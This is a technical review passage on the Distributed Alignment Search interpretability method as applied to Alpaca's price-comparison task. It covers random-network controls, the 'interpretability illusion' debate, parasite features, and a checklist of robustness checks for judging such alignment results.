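The remaining worry is that training a rotation with 16.8 million parameters might produce something that looks like the algorithm in any network. The team ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which can't do the task. The IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, so even the best alignment was barely better than always guessing the most common answer, which would have scored 66%.

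The training had found a way to make "yes" and "no" more likely without telling them apart. The team could do the same with "dog" and "give", which have nothing to do with prices. The alignments fell to 0% on all the robustness checks and on a second random network with a different seed. They could fall that far because a random network can answer with any word in its vocabulary, so it almost never produces "yes" or "no" without a subspace that pushes it towards them.

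A score in the high sixties therefore needs a robustness check before anyone takes it seriously, and the team adds that very large models might be more prone to such chance structure. The boundary results in Alpaca pass this check easily. But a random network is a weak control, because it has none of the knowledge of numbers that Alpaca gained in training. It can't show what the same search would find in a trained model that represents the amount and the bounds but compares them in some other way.

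### Later use of the task

The most substantial later study of the task is *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which uses a different model, Meta's newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In this version, called PriceTag, the prompt asks whether an item costs between two amounts and then gives its price, with numbers from 0 to 20. The model answers correctly 96% of the time. Changing the currency symbol lowers this to 91%, and adding typos lowers it to 80%.

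Huang and colleagues wanted to predict which answers would be wrong. They first used DAS on prompts that the model answers correctly to find the subspaces for the lower-bound and upper-bound checks. For a new prompt, they copied the contents of each subspace into several of those earlier prompts and tested whether the answers matched the algorithm's predictions. If the answers don't match, the model has probably failed to work out the comparison, and its answer to the new prompt is suspect.

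Each method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.50. With the new currency symbol, the swapping method scored 0.86, while the model's own confidence and a probe on the last token of the prompt each scored at most 0.63. On prompts in the original format, the probe did better than the swapping method, scoring 0.96 to its 0.91. This fits the idea that a probe can pick up cues that are reliable only on familiar prompts, while the boundary variables stay useful when the prompt's format changes.

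This is encouraging for the boundary account, but it isn't an independent replication. Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts co-wrote both papers, and Huang and colleagues took the boundary algorithm from the earlier paper without testing it against Mid-point Distance or Bracket Identity.

Their results also differ in detail from those of the Alpaca study. They place the lower-bound check at layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check at layers 11 and 12, which suggests that Llama 3 makes the comparisons one after the other. They also noticed that if the amount is below the lower bound, the model may take a shortcut and answer "no" without checking the upper bound. The answers would be the same as under Left and Right Boundary, but the second variable would have no role on those prompts.

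Both checks are at the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price. Llama 3 reads from left to right, so it hasn't yet seen the cents at that token. A comparison made there can only be approximate, and it can't tell 5.20 from 5.80 when the bound is 5.49. Testing whether the model later corrects for the cents would require test pairs in which the price and the bound have the same number of whole dollars.

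## When a high score can mislead

IIA measures how a network behaves after a researcher has overwritten some of its internal values, but people usually want to know how it behaves when left alone. Since late 2023, several papers have described ways in which a high IIA can mislead them about this, and the inventors of DAS have argued both sides of the issue.

### Joining an inactive pathway to an irrelevant one

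Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output, but its value is always 0. Only the third unit passes the input on to the output.

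If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). These differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, so copying the source's value along that direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if the direction stored the input. But the third unit, which normally determines the output by itself, still has the base's value of 1. Copying only the first unit or only the second would have left the output at 1. Copying along the diagonal direction succeeds because it adds half of the difference in the first unit to the second.

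Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that mention two people and then have one give something to the other. If the people are Mary and John, and John is giving, the next word should be "Mary". The variable was the order of the two names. They used DAS to find a single direction for it in each of two places after layer 8's attention step. One was the hidden values of an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. It computes 3,072 values and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 directions in it can't affect anything later. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in this task. The other place was the *residual stream*, the running representation of a token that every block reads from and adds to.

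| | MLP hidden values | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Effect without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Effect of swapping everything there | −8% | 123.6% |
| IIA of the learned direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

The effect is the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, so anything above 100% means the preference typically reversed. The "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated this with the part that doesn't affect the three attention heads that matter most for the task. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on information that the network can't use. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

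Seven researchers, including all five who wrote the Alpaca paper, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They apply the same removal test to the toy network's third unit, a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. Removing its disconnected part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore rejects the sound direction too.

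The figure of 1.8 depends on using the shortened direction without rescaling it. Scaled back to length 1, it gives an output of 5 and the sound direction passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction, because the two have the same remainder after the removal. Either way, the test can't separate them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy case, since rotating the hidden units would swap the roles. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix values from different components.

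Wu and colleagues also point out in their reply that an IIA of about 4% at the disputed GPT-2 site means the method failed to find anything, whereas the Alpaca alignments reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer their measure because several components can contribute to one answer, and three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. Wu and colleagues object that the measure can be high when the model's behavior has barely changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measured effect is about 50%, although the model still gives the same answer.

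This objection applies only weakly to the Alpaca result. The 4,096-number representations that Wu's team rotated come from Alpaca's residual stream. Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely there, because no earlier component can send information about a token around that token's residual stream. The swaps also changed Alpaca's answers. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later co-authored the version of Makelov's paper that appeared at ICLR 2024.

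### Maps that can match anything

DAS looks for variables by rotating a representation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if one allows any invertible function instead. They prove that any algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
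- No two inputs produce the same values at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of values leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if every input leaves a distinct trace in the network, an unrestricted map can work like a huge lookup table. It can identify the base and source inputs from their traces and produce whatever internal state leads to the predicted answer. Because the map does the computing, the match provides no information about the network.

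The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the same kind of sentence about two people, with one variable for the order of the names. When the map was an invertible neural network, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. With rotations, IIA on the 410-million-parameter model instead rose during training, roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to 100% only at the end.

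The choice of map also affected where variables seemed to be. In the small equality network from the original DAS paper, rotations were much worse at finding the two equality variables at the third layer than at earlier ones, but a more flexible map found them almost perfectly at every layer.

Boundless DAS allows only rotations, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Rotations barely beat guessing in the Alpaca study's random-network control, which is consistent with this. But the theorem makes the restriction to rotations a substantive assumption that Alpaca stores its variables in linear subspaces. If it stores one in some curved form, a rotation may miss it, and a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables that don't exist. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results in their own experiment, but say they can't justify this formally. They also found that rotations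 sometimes reached an IIA above the model's accuracy, and suspect the rotations had learned part of the task. Left Boundary's IIA also exceeds Alpaca's accuracy, although Wu's team explain this differently.

The theorem shows only that a matching map exists, not that training on a limited sample would find it or that it would work on inputs outside the sample. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it had a low IIA, but it did very well on new sentences with familiar names. A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data, like the 1,000 held-out pairs in the main Alpaca experiment, is therefore a weak safeguard. The transfer to a bracket absent from training is much better evidence, because a lookup table for the old bracket would fail on the new one.

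### Variables that the model doesn't use

A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation can find variables that the model almost certainly doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) find such variables with a map that can also stretch and mix two of the axes after the rotation. They then swap the value on one of those two axes.

The reason this matters is easiest to see in a formula. Swapping one axis changes the base representation to

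$$h^{*} = h_b + \langle r,\; h_s - h_b\rangle\, w,$$

where $r$ is the direction on which the swap measures the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction in which it moves the base. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ have to be the same. With a general linear map they can differ, so the swap can measure one thing and change another, by as much as it likes.

In the clearest example, the researchers trained a map for a deliberately nonsensical algorithm in which the subject's gender, rather than its number, decides the verb: "the man next to the counter is", "the woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, doesn't follow this rule, yet swapping the "gender" variable reliably made singular or plural verbs more likely. The map had linked a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The researchers call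 such a link a *parasite feature*. Unlike the inactive unit in Makelov's network, the direction that controls the verb can be one the model uses all the time.

Nobody would propose that rule seriously, but their other main case is a plausible hypothesis. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a yes/no variable for whether to carry a one. If one replaces that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in earlier work. The more flexible map found it with high accuracy, but three further results suggest that it is a parasite:

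- Removing the two-dimensional subspace left the model's accuracy on additions at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random subspaces gave 99.12% on average.
- The same method could make the carry variable change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible addition algorithm does this.
- When the researchers moved prompts to points all over the subspace and recorded the outputs, the direction that separated carry from no carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the two directions lined up.

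The removal result isn't conclusive by itself, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Even if the variable is a parasite, Llama might still have a genuine carry variable that it stores non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues note in their conclusion.

They also prove that rotations can find parasites, but under much stricter conditions. A rotation that combines two unrelated, perpendicular directions passes on only half of the difference, as in Makelov's toy network, and can't amplify it. Suppose that a model's values on the verb direction run from −3 to 3, and that the verb is reliably plural above 1 and singular below −1. A rotation is then sure to work only if men and women are each more than 4 units from the midpoint on the gender direction, on opposite sides. For a general linear map, half a unit would be enough, as long as the values within each gender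 vary little enough. Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so a parasite might exist even when those conditions aren't met.

Rotations were less effective than the more flexible map at making gender control the verb in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, but did about as well in GPT2-Medium. Their best result there was 2.53 on a logarithmic scale, against 2.46 for the map, and either one is roughly a twelvefold shift in favour of the intended verb form. The paper leaves open whether the rotations had found parasites in GPT2-Medium.

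For Alpaca, this concern is more serious than the earlier ones, because even a perfect IIA on the Price Tagging task wouldn't by itself rule out a parasite. Suppose Alpaca's representation separates amounts above the lower bound from amounts below it, but Alpaca doesn't use this information to answer. A subspace could combine that separation with a direction that pushes the answer towards "Yes" or "No". Swapping the subspace would push towards "Yes" when the comparison changes from false to true, towards "No" when it changes from true to false, and otherwise do nothing. The resulting answers would match Left Boundary in all nine combinations of base and source. None of these papers discusses this case.

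Restricting the search to rotations makes it harder to find a subspace that pushes the output toward an answer without being part of Alpaca's own mechanism, though a subspace of 100 to 400 axes gives the search more room than the single axis in these experiments. The "True/False" check also narrows the possibilities, since the push would have to favour an affirmative answer in either wording. The random network can't rule out such a subspace because it lacks Alpaca's knowledge of numbers.

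### What one average hides

Even when an alignment is genuine, its IIA doesn't show which inputs it fails on. Li, Tan and colleagues, including senior authors Thomas Icard and Atticus Geiger, propose sorting the inputs by whether swaps between them succeed (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026). They keep only inputs that the model gets right and connect two of them if swaps in both directions give the predicted answer. Then they look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to check that the grouping isn't an accident of the sample.

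In one toy case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a simple comparison. They started from the crude hypothesis that one place in the network stores the final answer, and DAS gave it an IIA of 0.78. Sorting the inputs produced two groups. In one, A and B were never both true, so the answer depended only on C. In the other, A and B were always both true, so the answer was true regardless of C. Swaps worked well within each group but often failed between them.

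One would expect this if the place stores only C. When A and B are both true in the base, the network answers "true" whatever value of C it receives, but the hypothesis predicts "false" if the source's answer was false. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, such failures would lower IIA to about 0.81 on random pairs, close to the observed score. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. The result also distinguished the model's algorithm from "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers.

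One experiment tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a pretrained model, retrieves an item from a list of ten by its position. Only 24% of input pairs connected. The hypothesis worked for the first three items and the last one but mostly failed for those in between.

However, a high score within a group can be trivial. In another experiment, a subspace meant to store the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so a subspace with no effect would also score high. Each group needs its own baseline, as the full data does.

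### Checks to ask for

Someone judging a result from DAS or Boundless DAS should now look for five checks besides the IIA. The Alpaca study ran two of them and part of a third.

| Check | What it can expose | In the Alpaca study |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out variations | An alignment that fits only its training inputs | Yes, with a new bracket, prefixes and answer words |
| Random-model control | A search flexible enough to match any network | Yes, on the first layer of a random LLaMA-7B |
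| Removal of the subspace | A variable that the model doesn't need | No |
| Map of outputs across the subspace | A link between unrelated directions | No |
| Sorting of failures | Inputs on which the explanation breaks down | Partly, by whether Alpaca's own answer was right |

To run the removal check on Alpaca, one could replace the values on the learned axes with their averages and measure task accuracy. The check needs a control with random subspaces of the same size, because removing any few hundred axes might lower accuracy. If Alpaca implements Left and Right Boundary, removing the lower-bound variable should make it do worse on amounts below or inside the bracket, but not on amounts above it, where the upper-bound check alone determines the answer. Since the variables also appear near the end of the prompt, the removal may have to cover both places.

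Mapping outputs is harder for a subspace with hundreds of axes than for one with two. A reasonable substitute is to find the direction within the subspace that best separates amounts above the lower bound from those below it, and the direction within it that most changes the answer. If the two are nearly at right angles, the alignment is probably spurious.

The obvious swaps to sort first are the 12% that fail even when Alpaca answers both original questions correctly. If these failures involve amounts within a few cents of a bound, Alpaca may be making a rough comparison. If they occur mainly between inputs with very different brackets, the subspace may store something about the bracket as well as the result of the comparison.
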